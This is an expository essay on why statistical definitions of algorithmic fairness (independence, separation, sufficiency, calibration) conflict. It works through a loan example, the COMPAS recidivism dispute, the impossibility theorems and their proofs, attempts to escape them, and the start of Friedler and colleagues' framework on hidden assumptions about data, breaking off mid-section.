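# Why machine-learning fairness definitions appear to conflict: different concepts or hidden assumptions

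## What do the competing definitions of fairness require?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether predictions from data, and the decisions people base on them, treat people fairly. Banks use such predictions to choose borrowers, employers use them to sift applicants, and some US courts use them to help decide who waits for trial in jail. Most of the research concerns groups such as races and sexes, and much of it tries to define "fair" as a condition that anyone with the records can check. There are now dozens of these conditions, and several of the best known cannot all hold at once except in unusual circumstances. Researchers disagree about how to interpret this conflict. The conditions may express different ideas of fairness, or their defenders may share one idea but make different unstated assumptions, such as whether the records are accurate.

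The conflict between fairness definitions is older than machine learning. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers proposed rival definitions of a fair school or employment test and showed that they could not all be satisfied at once (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026, *The Pokémon Theorem*). The conflict resurfaced in 2016, when journalists and a software company examined the same Florida court records and reached opposite conclusions about whether a tool called COMPAS was fair. Both sides had their main figures right, and explaining how that can happen requires a few terms.

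### Scores, decisions and errors

A predictive model takes facts about a person, such as income and debts, and returns a score, S, that estimates how likely the person is to have a certain outcome, such as repaying a loan. Somebody then uses the score to make a yes-or-no decision, D, usually by setting a threshold. Applicants who score above the threshold get the loan (D = 1) and the rest do not (D = 0). Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, strictly separates predictions from decisions, arguing that people can use a perfectly fair prediction unfairly.

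The model learns from past cases. Each case has a label, Y, for its recorded outcome, which is 1 if the loan was repaid and 0 if the borrower defaulted. Records can be wrong, but the definitions below take Y as given. A group's base rate is the share of its members with Y = 1.

Setting decisions against labels gives four counts. In lending, a true positive is a repayer who gets the loan and a false positive is a defaulter who gets it; a true negative is a defaulter whom the lender refuses and a false negative is a repayer whom the lender refuses. The false positive rate is the share of defaulters who get the loan. The false negative rate is the share of repayers who do not. ("Positive" is not a word of praise. For a tool that predicts crime, a positive is a forecast that someone will offend.)

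Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups, A and B, and we know who would repay, including those the lender rejects. No real lender knows this. Sixty applicants in group A and 40 in group B would repay. In both groups, the lender approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would default.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved (true positives) | 48 | 32 |
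| Repayers refused (false negatives) | 12 | 8 |
| Defaulters approved (false positives) | 8 | 12 |
| Defaulters refused (true negatives) | 32 | 48 |
| All approvals | 56 | 44 |

Is this lender fair? The answer depends on which row, or which ratio of rows, one thinks should match.

### The criteria

A single fairness condition often has four or five names. In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) complained of the field's "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation". Most of the conditions are forms of group fairness, which requires some statistic to be equal across groups. G denotes a person's group.

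**Independence** requires that scores or decisions be distributed alike in each group. For decisions, where it also goes by statistical parity or demographic parity, the condition is

$$P(D=1 \mid G=A) = P(D=1 \mid G=B).$$

The lender fails independence because it approves 56% of applicants in A and 44% in B. Independence is based on the idea that each group has an equal claim to the benefit, so each group's share of the loans should match its share of the applicants. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, finds it well suited to hiring and admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime. Its best-known weakness is that a lender with perfect foresight would violate it by approving exactly the 60 people in A and the 40 in B who would repay. Hedden doubts that anyone could call such a lender unfair for that alone.

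**Separation** requires that, among people with the same outcome, scores or decisions be distributed alike in each group. For decisions this means equal error rates:

$$P(D=1 \mid Y=y, G=A) = P(D=1 \mid Y=y, G=B), \quad y = 0, 1.$$

The lender in this example satisfies separation, also called equalized odds or error rate balance, by construction. In either group, a repayer has an 80% chance of approval and a defaulter has a 20% chance. Defenders of separation think that people who behave alike should fare alike. On this view, if repayers in B had worse odds than repayers in A, they would be penalized for the group they belong to.

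**Sufficiency** turns the condition round. It starts from the score and requires that people with the same score have the outcome equally often in each group:

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s, G=A) = P(Y=1 \mid S=s, G=B) \quad \text{for every } s.$$

The usual gloss is that a score should mean the same thing for everyone, or, as Hedden prefers, that it should carry the same weight as evidence. Chouldechova calls this condition calibration, but most writers keep that word for something stronger. **Calibration within groups** adds that the score must be the actual frequency, so that of the people who score 0.7, 70% have the outcome, in every group:

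$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s, G=g) = s.$$

An example in Stewart (2022), *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment*, shows why one might want the stronger form. A hypothetical crime-prediction tool gives some people a score of 0.8, but only half of them reoffend. If the same is true in every racial group, sufficiency holds. No one is treated worse than their counterparts in another group, but the tool is too harsh on all of them.

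Stewart also doubts that calibration alone is enough. In the loan example, a lender could ignore everything about the applicants except their group, giving everyone in A a score of 0.6 and everyone in B a score of 0.4. These scores are perfectly calibrated within groups, but with a threshold of 0.5, the lender approves all of A and none of B.

**Predictive parity** applies the idea behind sufficiency to decisions. People who receive a positive decision must have the outcome equally often in each group:

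$$P(Y=1 \mid D=1, G=A) = P(Y=1 \mid D=1, G=B).$$

The original lender does not meet this definition. Of the 56 applicants it approves in A, 48 repay (85.7%), and of the 44 it approves in B, 32 repay (72.7%), so an approval is weaker evidence of creditworthiness in B than in A.

Chouldechova points out that calibrated scores can fail predictive parity. Suppose 50 people in each group clear the threshold. If A has 40 people with a calibrated score of 0.9 and 10 with 0.6, then 42 of the 50 repay. If B has 10 people at 0.9 and 40 at 0.6, only 33 do. Predictive parity fails because more of the approved people in B have scores close to the threshold, even though each score corresponds to the same repayment rate in both groups.

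**Individual fairness** drops groups altogether and requires that people who are similar for the task get similar decisions. To state it one needs a similarity metric, d, a rule that says how far apart two people are for the purpose at hand. In a common form, for any two people x and x′,

$$|S(x) - S(x')| \le d(x, x').$$

Two applicants at distance zero must get the same score, and two who are close must get close scores. The whole difficulty is in choosing the distance measure d. If d counts only income and debt, two applicants who match on both must get the same score, but if d also counts postcode, their scores may differ when their postcodes do. The loan table has no information about which applicants were similar, so it is not enough to determine whether the lender is fair in this sense.

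### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Its questionnaire covers topics such as prior arrests, employment and housing, but not race. In May 2016 the US news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool, then sold by a company called Northpointe, was biased against black defendants.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* matched defendants' 2013 and 2014 scores from Broward County, Florida, to their criminal records. It counted anyone arrested again within two years as a reoffender and treated every score above 4 (the company's "medium" and "high" bands) as a prediction of reoffending. It compared 3,696 black defendants with 2,454 white defendants.

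| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Higher-risk score | 59% | 35% |
| Higher-risk score, among those with no new arrest (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Low-risk score, among those with a new arrest (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among those with a higher-risk score | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica's case rests on two error rates that differ by race, which violates separation. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely to have received a lower-risk score.

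Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the charge of bias, arguing that a higher-risk score was about equally predictive for both races. Predictive parity therefore held, or nearly held. The company attributed the unequal error rates to the groups' different score distributions, which would produce such a pattern even under an unbiased scoring rule.

In September 2016, three criminal-justice researchers, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, sided with the company on the statistics, though they said they were not advocating for the tool. Their paper, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, reported rearrest rates of 29% for white and 35% for black defendants in the low-risk band, 53% and 56% in the medium band, and 73% and 75% in the high band. These rates approximately satisfy sufficiency, and the small gaps do not suggest that the score overstates black defendants' risk.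 The researchers also objected that ProPublica had reduced the scale's three bands to two, and that combining medium with high inflated the false positives.

The objection is reasonable, but separation is still violated. When Flores and colleagues counted only the high band as a positive, false positive rates fell to 14% for black defendants and 5% for white ones. The gap shrank in percentage points but grew as a ratio, from about double to about triple, as ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* noted.

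The two sides also ran regressions, but these mostly don't add independent evidence because they repeat the difference between separation and sufficiency. ProPublica predicted the score from race, holding later reoffending, prior crimes, age and gender fixed, and found black defendants 45% more likely to get a higher score. Like separation, this compares the scores of people with the same outcome. Flores and colleagues predicted reoffending from race, holding the score, age and gender fixed, and found that race added nothing significant. Their analysis compares outcomes among people with the same score, as sufficiency does.

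It is easy to confuse the share of non-reoffenders who were scored as higher risk with the share of higher-risk defendants who did not reoffend. In its reply to the company, ProPublica wrote that 45% of "black, higher risk defendants were misclassified", but the 45% is a share of the black defendants who did not reoffend. Among defendants with a higher-risk score, 37% of black defendants and 41% of white defendants had no new arrest, so the racial gap is reversed on that measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* contains the same mistake in its definition of the false positive rate.

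The statistician Andrew Gelman, whom ProPublica consulted, said that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view and biased from the defendant's. A judge wants to know what a score implies, while a defendant who will not reoffend wants to know the chance of getting a bad score anyway. Chouldechova, working from the same data, confirmed both sets of findings. She found that COMPAS was roughly calibrated in her weaker sense and satisfied predictive parity at the cut-off ProPublica used and above, but that its error rates were unequal at every cut-off she checked. The numbers should be treated with some caution, because Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, faults the way ProPublica built its two-year data. But the parties were using much the same numbers, so their opposite verdicts need some other explanation.

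### What "conflict" can mean

People who say that fairness criteria conflict may have any of three situations in mind.

Some requirements contradict each other in every case. For example, a lender can't both "use one threshold for everybody" and "use a lower threshold for group B", whoever applies. The statistical criteria above, however, can all be met for some sets of applicants. If the loan example had 50 people who repay in each group, and the lender still approved 80% of those who repay and 20% of those who don't, it would approve 50 people in each group, of whom 40 repay. Approval rates and error rates would match, and 80% of approved applicants would repay in both groups, so independence, separation and predictive parity would all hold.

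The conflict in the original example depends on the data. With 60 repayers in one group and 40 in the other, and a lender who makes mistakes, theorems by Chouldechova and others prove that, outside special cases, no choice of approvals can satisfy all the criteria. Perfect foresight would help only in part, since a lender who approved exactly the repayers would satisfy separation and predictive parity but still violate independence. The theorems apply when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, so they do not show that neutrality is impossible in principle, as the conclusion Hedden quotes, "Race neutrality is not attainable", might suggest.

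Other aims are compatible, but pursuing one makes another harder to achieve. Suppose the lender wants to raise approvals in B from 44 to 56, to match A. It must pick 12 more people from the 56 it refused. Only 8 of those 56 would repay, so if it picks at random, about 10 of the 12 new loans will go bad. The lender can do this, but somebody has to decide whether equal approval rates are worth the extra defaults. Matsui Smola and Smola work out this tradeoff in general form, as a frontier between partial fairness and predictive power. The further apart the base rates are, the more fairness one gives up for the same predictive power.

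This does not yet settle whether people who prefer different criteria have different ideas of fairness. Neither does the maxim "treat like cases alike", because both sides of the COMPAS dispute can claim it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes. One side counts people as alike if they go on to behave the same way, and the other counts them as alike if they have the same score.

Two people can hold different concepts of fairness even if they agree on every fact about the loan table, including that the repayment records are accurate, that they measure what a lender ought to care about, and why fewer people in B repay. One might consider the decisions fair because repayers have the same chance of approval in both groups, while the other objects that approved applicants repay at different rates in each. More data would not settle this disagreement. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence*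 (2025) describes fairness as an essentially contested concept, one on which people may agree in the abstract and still disagree about how to realise it, and this example would fit that description.

The two people might instead disagree because of a hidden assumption. Suppose both think that those who repay should have an equal chance of approval, but one suspects that the branch serving group B records late payments as defaults. If 20 of B's 60 recorded defaulters in fact repaid, and the lender approved them at the same 20% rate as the other recorded defaulters, then B has 60 true repayers and the lender approved 36 of them, or 60%, compared with 80% in A. The equal rates that satisfied the other person existed only in the branch's records. The two could settle this disagreement without a theory of fairness by checking how the branch recorded late payments.

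## What do the impossibility theorems prove, and on what premises?

Suppose the two people check the branch's records and find them accurate. Repayers in both groups still have the same chance of approval, but approved applicants in B still repay less often than those in A. Moving the threshold will not make both measures equal across the groups, and Chouldechova explained why with an equation.

### One equation for four rates

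Take a group of n applicants with base rate p. It contains pn people who would repay, and the lender approves a share 1 − FNR of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. It also contains (1 − p)n people who would default, and the lender approves a share FPR of those, where FPR is the false positive rate. The numbers of good and bad approvals are therefore

$$TP = pn(1-FNR), \qquad FP = (1-p)n \cdot FPR.$$

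The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of approved applicants who repay, which predictive parity requires to be equal across groups. Since PPV = TP/(TP + FP), there are (1 − PPV)/PPV bad approvals for every good one. Setting that ratio equal to FP/TP and solving for FPR gives

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\cdot(1-FNR).$$

In group A of the loan example, 60 people would repay and 40 would default. The lender approves 48 of those who would repay and 8 of those who would default, so the right-hand side is 60/40 × 8/48 × 0.8 = 0.2. In group B it is 40/60 × 12/32 × 0.8 = 0.2. Both results match the share of defaulters the lender approves in each group, which is 20%.

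The lender can adjust three of these numbers but not p. If PPV and FNR are equal in the two groups and p is not, FPR has to differ. Suppose the lender wants approvals in B to be as reliable as in A, with 6 repayments in every 7 loans, while still approving 80% of repayers. The false positive rate in B must then fall to 2/3 × 1/6 × 0.8, or 8.9%, less than half the 20% rate in A. Keeping it at 20% with the same reliability would mean approving 180% of the people in B who would repay, which is impossible.

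The equation also shows roughly how much of the COMPAS gap comes from base rates. With base rates of 51% and 39%, a tool with equal PPV and equal FNR would have a false positive rate 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was nearly 2 because COMPAS at that cut-off also flagged a larger share of black reoffenders than of white reoffenders (72% against 52%), which a slightly higher PPV for black defendants only partly offset. Any tool with predictive parity would therefore have had some imbalance in its error rates, but not necessarily this one.

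There is an exception if the lender approves no defaulters. PPV is then 1 and FPR is 0 in both groups, so the equation holds whatever the base rates are. Matsui Smola and Smola show that the only other exception is to approve no repayers. A lender who approved half of the repayers in each group and nobody else would therefore satisfy both predictive parity and equal error rates. But a refusal would still imply a different chance of repayment in each group, since 30 of the 70 people refused in A would have repaid (43%), compared with 20 of the 80 in B (25%).

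### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's equation concerns yes-or-no decisions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. Their conditions are calibration within groups and two kinds of balance: people who have the outcome should receive the same average score in each group, and so should people who do not have it. Balance is weaker than separation, which requires the whole distribution of scores to match. A score can meet all three conditions only when the groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction.

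The proof is short. If a score is calibrated, then ten people who score 0.7 include seven who repay, and their scores add up to seven. The same is true at every other score, so the scores in a group add up to its number of repayers, and the average score equals the base rate p. Now let y be the average score of repayers and x the average score of defaulters. The group's average is the weighted average of the two, so

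$$p\,y + (1-p)\,x = p, \qquad \text{or} \qquad x = \frac{p}{1-p}(1-y).$$

Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. In the loan example, calibration requires x = 1.5(1 − y) for A and x = 0.67(1 − y) for B. These lines meet only at y = 1 and x = 0, where every repayer scores 1 and every defaulter scores 0. If repayers average 0.8 in both groups, for example, defaulters must average 0.30 in A and 0.13 in B, which violates balance. When the base rates are equal, the two lines coincide and there are many solutions, including the uninformative one that gives everybody the same score.

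Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version. If each condition holds within a relative error ε, then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or people with the outcome score at least 1 − f(ε) on average in both groups, where

$$f(\varepsilon) = \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\max\left(1,\; 3\sqrt{\varepsilon} + \tfrac{3}{4}\right).$$

An error of 1% gives f = 0.105. Two groups whose base rates differ by 20 percentage points can then meet the conditions only if repayers score about 0.9 on average, which few lenders could achieve. At an error of 5%, f is 0.32, so the theorem places no restriction on the same two groups. The theorem rules out near-equality when the tolerance is very small, but leaves open how much room a moderate tolerance gives.

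### Why any two of the three criteria conflict

These results involve calibration and error rates, but independence also conflicts with both separation and sufficiency. Matsui Smola and Smola derive all three pairwise conflicts from the law of total expectation, the rule that a group's average is the weighted average of the averages of its parts. They work with whole distributions, but the argument is the same at a single threshold. Throughout, the base rates p_A and p_B differ.

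**Independence and separation.** Pick any threshold. Let a be the share of repayers who score above it and b the share of defaulters who do. Under separation, a and b are the same in both groups, so the share of group g above the threshold is p_g a + (1 − p_g)b. Subtracting group B from group A leaves

$$(p_A - p_B)(a - b).$$

Independence requires this gap in approval rates to be zero. Since the base rates differ, a must equal b. This holds at every threshold, so the scores of repayers and defaulters have the same distribution. A score can therefore satisfy both criteria only if it carries no information about who will repay. The lender in the example has a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, which gives 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, the gap between its approval rates of 56% and 44%.

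The same proof applies to a model's input features. Some researchers have tried to remove group information from data, hoping that every model trained on the result will be fair. If the resulting features satisfy independence and separation exactly, they no longer contain any information that helps predict the outcome.

**Independence and sufficiency.** Sufficiency requires f(s), the share of people with score s who repay, to be the same in both groups. Averaging f over a group's members gives that group's base rate. Independence requires both groups to have the same distribution of scores, so under both criteria the averages, and therefore the base rates, would be equal. Because the base rates differ, no score satisfies both criteria. Perfect prediction doesn't, as the lender with perfect foresight showed, and neither does giving everyone the same score, because people with that score would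 repay 60% of the time in A and 40% in B.

**Separation and sufficiency.** The average of f(S) in each group is again its base rate. Let y be the average of f(S) among repayers and x the average among defaulters, both equal across groups by separation. Then p_g = p_g y + (1 − p_g)x in each group, and subtracting one from the other gives

$$p_A - p_B = (p_A - p_B)(y - x),$$

so y − x = 1. Since f is a share and lies between 0 and 1, it has to be 1 for every repayer and 0 for every defaulter. In other words, the score reveals the outcome. It need not literally be 1 or 0: giving every repayer 0.8 and every defaulter 0.75 would also work, although those scores would be badly calibrated. For a calibrated score f(s) = s, and the argument becomes the proof of Kleinberg and colleagues.

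So the three conflicts differ in severity. One leaves only useless scores, one leaves only perfect scores, and one leaves none.

### What the proofs assume

Unequal base rates and imperfect prediction are explicit conditions of the theorems. Other premises are easier to overlook because they are built into the notation.

The proofs compare criteria that use the same outcome, Y, and Kleinberg and colleagues describe the recorded classes as the "correct" answer. Suppose a critic of a crime-prediction tool measures its error rates against actual offending, while its defender measures calibration against arrests. Their findings could both hold without contradicting any theorem, because the groups might have equal rates of offending but unequal rates of arrest.

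The theorems also assume a fixed population, so the same people with the same outcomes appear in every calculation, and nobody behaves differently because of the rule. This assumption fits a table of past loans better than a lending policy that applicants know about in advance. The groups are fixed too, which Stewart shows is a real restriction. Eliminating one form of bias between races can make it impossible to eliminate the same form between men and women, and a score that is unbiased for both groupings can still be biased against black women. In the Broward County data, ProPublica found unequal error rates by sex as well as by race.

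Finally, each theorem applies all its criteria to the same object. Kleinberg and colleagues impose calibration and balance on one score, and Chouldechova imposes predictive parity and equal error rates on one decision. So neither proof rules out a calibrated score that leads to decisions with equal error rates.

The theorems hold whether the scores come from a neural network, a questionnaire or a judge's intuition, and regardless of why the base rates differ. A violation of one of the criteria is therefore weak evidence of a fault in the decision-maker's method, unless the critic can name a method that would have done better.

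### Keeping calibration and one error rate

Several researchers have tried to escape the theorems by weakening a criterion or dropping a premise. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) keeps calibration but requires equality in only one kind of error, such as the average score of people who do not have the outcome. This is often possible. Their method takes the group with the better predictions and replaces the scores of some randomly chosen members with the group's base rate. The scores stay calibrated because these people are a random sample of the group and so have the outcome at that rate.

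In the loan example, the calibrated scores above average 0.8 for repayers in both groups, 0.30 for defaulters in A and 0.13 for defaulters in B. To raise the average for B's defaulters to A's level, the lender has to replace a random 62.5% of the scores in B with 0.4. This lowers the average for B's repayers from 0.8 to 0.55. Nobody in A gains, and creditworthy people in B lose a great deal, most of them because of a random draw.

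Pleiss and colleagues prove that no other method makes fewer errors. If the scores for the worse-predicted group are already as good as the data allow, any calibrated solution must raise the other group's error to the same level. They also show that equalising a second measure of error as well brings back the original impossibility.

Their experiments had mixed results. In predicting heart disease, the middle-aged and older groups already had similar error costs, so the adjustment was small. In predicting income, equalising the false negative rate between men and women widened the gap in false positives. The method failed on COMPAS because even if every white defendant received the white base rate as a score, white defendants who did not reoffend would still have lower scores on average than their black counterparts. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that practitioners may do better to choose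 either calibration or equal error rates than to compromise.

### Calibrated scores, equal-error decisions

*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) drops the premise that calibration and equal error rates apply to the same object. It requires the score to be calibrated within groups and the decision to have equal error rates across groups, with one threshold for everyone.

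The lender in the loan example can already do this by scoring each applicant with the share who repay among applicants in the same group who received the same decision. In A, approved applicants score 0.857 and refused applicants 0.273. In B, the scores are 0.727 and 0.143. All four scores are calibrated, and a common threshold of 0.5 reproduces the lender's decisions, with their equal error rates. This does not contradict the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, because the scores themselves are not balanced, with repayers averaging 0.74 in A and 0.61 in B.

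The example works because every approved class repays more than half the time and every refused class less than half. Reich and Vijaykumar prove in general that a decision can come from calibrated scores with a common threshold t if and only if, in each group, approved people have the outcome at a rate of at least t and refused people at a rate below t. The example easily meets this condition at a threshold of 0.5. If the lender required a 90% chance of repayment, its approval rate for repayers in B would have to be at least 13.5 times its rate for defaulters, compared with 4 times now. It could do that only with better information or by approving very few people.

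Reich and Vijaykumar's method, applied to COMPAS with a cut-off of 0.54, removed the racial gap in error rates and kept the scores calibrated. Pleiss and colleagues reached an apparently opposite result on the same tool because they measured errors differently. They average the scores of people who did not reoffend, while Reich and Vijaykumar count how many of those people score above the cut-off. Large differences in scores can be absent from that count if they are on the same side of the cut-off.

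Their other experiment used a US household survey with more than 1,800 variables to predict who would be able to pay rent, mortgage and utilities two years later. It compared people with at most a secondary education to people with more, and required only that the same share of creditworthy people in each group get loans.

| | Creditworthy people approved, more educated | Creditworthy people approved, less educated | Lender's loss |
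|---|---|---|---|
| All variables, most accurate score | 79.5% | 66.1% | 0.517 |
| All variables, calibrated with equal approval of the creditworthy | 72.7% | 72.7% | 0.532 |
| Sensitive variables removed, most accurate score | 60.3% | 51.8% | 0.591 |

Equalising cost the lender about 3%, and also requiring calibration cost it nothing more. Removing sensitive variables was worse for the lender and for creditworthy applicants in both groups, although many people regard it as the obvious way to be fair.

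The method has several drawbacks. Predictive parity still fails. Some people's scores change at random, and more educated applicants lose approvals that the most accurate score would have given them. The equality also holds only at the chosen threshold. Reich and Vijaykumar can extend it to a range of thresholds by leaving a gap in the scores, but this makes the scores less accurate and the conditions harder to meet. A judge who reads the score and then uses discretion may not apply any fixed threshold.

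Both sides in the COMPAS dispute judged decisions at the same cut-off, where Chouldechova's equation still applies, so the dispute did not rest on a confusion between scores and decisions.

### A weaker form of calibration

Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, keep equal error rates and look for a condition weaker than calibration to combine with them. Two natural candidates, sufficiency and base rate tracking, fail. Sufficiency fails because of the conflict proved above. Base rate tracking requires the difference between average score and base rate to be the same in every group, and it is compatible with balanced scores only in the same two cases as calibration.

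Their own proposal, Spanning, requires each group's base rate to lie between the lowest and highest scores in that group. If 25% of a group reoffend and every member has a score above 0.25, the tool overestimates the group's risk, and Spanning rules this out. Spanning is compatible with separation even when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect.

The drawback is that Spanning is a very weak condition. If the lender's yes-or-no decisions count as scores of 1 and 0, the loan example satisfies it, as does any set of decisions with at least one approval and one refusal in each group. A score of 0.7 no longer has to mean a 70% chance of anything. Nielsen and Stewart accept that Spanning is weak, and offer it as a necessary condition of fairness rather than a sufficient one. They consider the objection that a company could satisfy it by giving out a few scores of 0 and 1, and reply that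 this might upset the error rates, and that nobody can guarantee equal error rates this way without knowing the outcomes in advance. They are right about exact equality, but in a large population, deciding by coin flip makes the error rates almost equal and satisfies Spanning too. Spanning and equal error rates are compatible partly because together they permit such uninformative rules.

Like calibration, spanning can hold for every possible division of the population only if prediction is perfect. Some divisions include groups of one person, whose base rate is 0 or 1, and that person's score would have to match it.

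### Accepting approximate equality

Another response is to accept approximate equality, as Bell and colleagues did in 2023. A more accurate lender might approve 48 of the 60 repayers and 4 of the 40 defaulters in A, and 32 of the 40 repayers and 3 of the 60 defaulters in B. That is 80% of repayers in each group, with false positive rates of 10% in A and 5% in B. Of the approved applicants, 92% repay in A and 91% in B. With a tolerance of five percentage points, this lender satisfies predictive parity and equal error rates, although the base rates are 20 points apart.

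It is less clear whether the tolerance is reasonable, because a defaulter in A is still twice as likely to get a loan as a defaulter in B. Somebody has to decide whether the difference between the two rates or their ratio matters.

For calibrated scores, Matsui Smola and Smola give a bound that is easier to use than the function f. Suppose the average scores of repayers differ by at most τ between the groups, and so do those of defaulters. Then the average distance between a person's score and their actual outcome of 0 or 1 is at most

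$$\frac{\tau}{|p_A - p_B|}.$$

With base rates 20 points apart, a tolerance of 0.02 requires an average error of at most 0.10, so the score must be very accurate. A tolerance of 0.10 allows an average error of 0.5, which no calibrated score exceeds, so the bound excludes nothing once the tolerance reaches half the difference in base rates. Approximate equality is a practical answer when base rates are close or predictions are good, but much less practical when base rates differ a lot and the outcome is hard to predict.

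### Letting people respond to the rule

The remaining attempt drops the assumption that the population is fixed. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, treat the outcome as something people choose, partly in response to how an institution will classify them and the consequences of that classification, so base rates depend on the classification rule. Earlier work on strategic behaviour mostly considered people who change how they look to the algorithm, for example by tidying up an application, which leaves base rates unchanged.

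In their construction, the institution first equalises error rates across groups, adding randomness where necessary. It then adjusts the stakes, meaning the size of the fine, benefit or other consequence attached to a decision, until both groups behave alike. In the loan example the error rates are already equal, so the lender would only need to adjust the stakes. It might offer borrowers in B a larger rebate for repaying, so that 60% of them would repay, as in A. The two halves of the loan table would then be identical, and predictive parity would hold along with equal error rates.

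But the lender would then offer different terms to people who received the same decision. Penn and Patty say explicitly that this replaces one inequality with another, and they do not recommend it in general. They compare it to means-tested benefits and to fines that rise with income. Equal stakes are compatible with both statistical criteria only in some circumstances.

The approach also requires an outcome that people can change. It would not work for the test Kleinberg and colleagues mention for carriers of a disease more common in women than in men, because no reward or penalty will alter who is a carrier. Where incentives do work, the theorem's fixed base rates describe how people behave under the current rule, and a critic can reasonably ask whether a different rule would change those rates.

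### Can a checklist certify fairness?

These attempts all aim to satisfy a short list of criteria. Matsui Smola and Smola's "Pokémon theorem" (2026), named after the game's slogan about catching them all, states that no finite checklist can certify that a model is fair, even if a lender satisfies every item on it. Unlike the earlier theorems, it applies even when the base rates are equal.

Many criteria compare an average in the two groups, such as the share of people a lender approves. Two groups can have the same average income even if everyone in A earns $50,000, while half of B earns $30,000 and the other half $70,000. An auditor can also test how widely incomes vary, but two groups could pass that test too and still differ in some other way.

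To make this general, Matsui Smola and Smola represent each group's data as a point in an infinite-dimensional space, built so that two groups share a point only if their data have the same distribution. The arrow δ runs from one group's point to the other's. Each criterion corresponds to a direction in the space, and the groups satisfy it if δ has no component in that direction. A finite list of criteria covers only finitely many directions, so δ can be at right angles to all of them without being zero. The groups then satisfy every criterion on the list but fail a further one whose direction is δ.

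The result depends on data that can take infinitely many values. If the number of values is limited, a long enough list of tests is conclusive. The result also concerns certainty, and in practice a short list can capture most of the difference between groups. When Matsui Smola and Smola chose the tests that captured the most variation in the data, 2 tests were enough to leave only 10% of the squared difference between black and white defendants in the COMPAS data. Reaching the same level took 12 tests for men and women in a US income dataset, and 30 for white and non-white respondents in Californian census data.

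Matsui Smola and Smola call whatever difference remains "residual unfairness" and conclude that unfairness originates in the data, not in the algorithm. The mathematics shows only that the groups' data differ. Calling this unfair requires assuming that any difference between the groups' data is unfair, which is an assumption about the concept of fairness. This assumption matters in one of their own constructions, where two groups have equal base rates, identically distributed scores and matching error rates at every threshold, but different underlying features. Suppose the difference is that more people in one group own bicycles, and the lender's score takes no account of bicycles. A test of equal bicycle ownership would detect the difference, but it is hard to see what complaint anyone in either group could make about the lender.

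In an appendix, Matsui Smola and Smola acknowledge that whether a difference matters for a particular decision depends on the application. This dependence limits what the theorem can establish about fairness, because someone with a definite view of which differences matter may need only a few tests. For example, someone who thinks a lender is fair whenever its error rates match needs only two comparisons, and the theorem gives no reason to add a third.

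## What do Friedler and colleagues show about assumptions behind the data?

The impossibility theorems take the recorded outcomes as given, whether or not they are accurate. Two people could accept every proof and still prefer different criteria because only one of them trusts the records. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, built a mathematical framework for this kind of disagreement. They argue that rival definitions of fairness depend on different beliefs about how well data reflect people, and that researchers seldom state which belief they hold.

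### Three spaces

Their running example is a college that wants to admit applicants with high potential, which might consist of intelligence, diligence and grit (perseverance towards a goal). Nobody can measure these qualities, or constructs, directly. The construct space contains applicants as they really are, and the distance between any two correctly reflects how alike they are for the purpose of admission. The observed space contains what the college can see, such as test scores, school grades and answers to a questionnaire about grit. The decision space contains the results, which could be a yes or no for each applicant or a finer-grained measure, such as predicted performance at college.

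Measurement takes applicants from the construct space to the observed space, and the college's algorithm, or mechanism, takes them from there to the decision space. The college controls only the mechanism, but Friedler and colleagues define fairness over the whole journey. A process f is fair if people who are close in the construct space end up close in the decision space:

$$d_{\text{construct}}(x, y) \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; d_{\text{decision}}(f(x), f(y)) \le \varepsilon'.$$

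This is a form of individual fairness whose similarity metric belongs to a space that nobody can see.

### Distortion and structural bias

The distortion of a mapping is the largest change it makes to the distance between any two people. Suppose two applicants have true abilities of 70 and 72 on a 100-point scale, and a test gives them 68 and 75. The distance between them has grown from 2 to 7, so the test has a distortion of at least 5. A test that took ten points off everybody would have no distortion, because the distances between people would stay the same.

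A test that took ten points off group B alone would be worse, because it would no longer compare members of B correctly with members of A, though it would still compare them correctly with each other. To detect this, Friedler and colleagues define group skew as the ratio of how much a mapping changes the distances between groups to how much it changes the distances within them. They measure the distance between two groups by the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance one would have to move the members of one group to make its distribution match the other's. Data have structural bias when the skew between the construct space and the observed space exceeds some threshold. As a possible case, they cite research finding that verbal questions on the SAT, a US admissions test, work differently for African-American test-takers.

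If the test takes exactly ten points off everyone in B, distances within each group stay the same and the denominator is zero. Friedler and colleagues call this unlikely and handle it by adding a little random noise, of size δ, to the data. But a flat penalty on one group is the simplest structural bias, and the amount of it they would measure depends on the δ the analyst picks.

### Two assumptions about what nobody can see

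Since the college can't observe the construct space, it has to assume something about it. Friedler and colleagues state two possible axioms:

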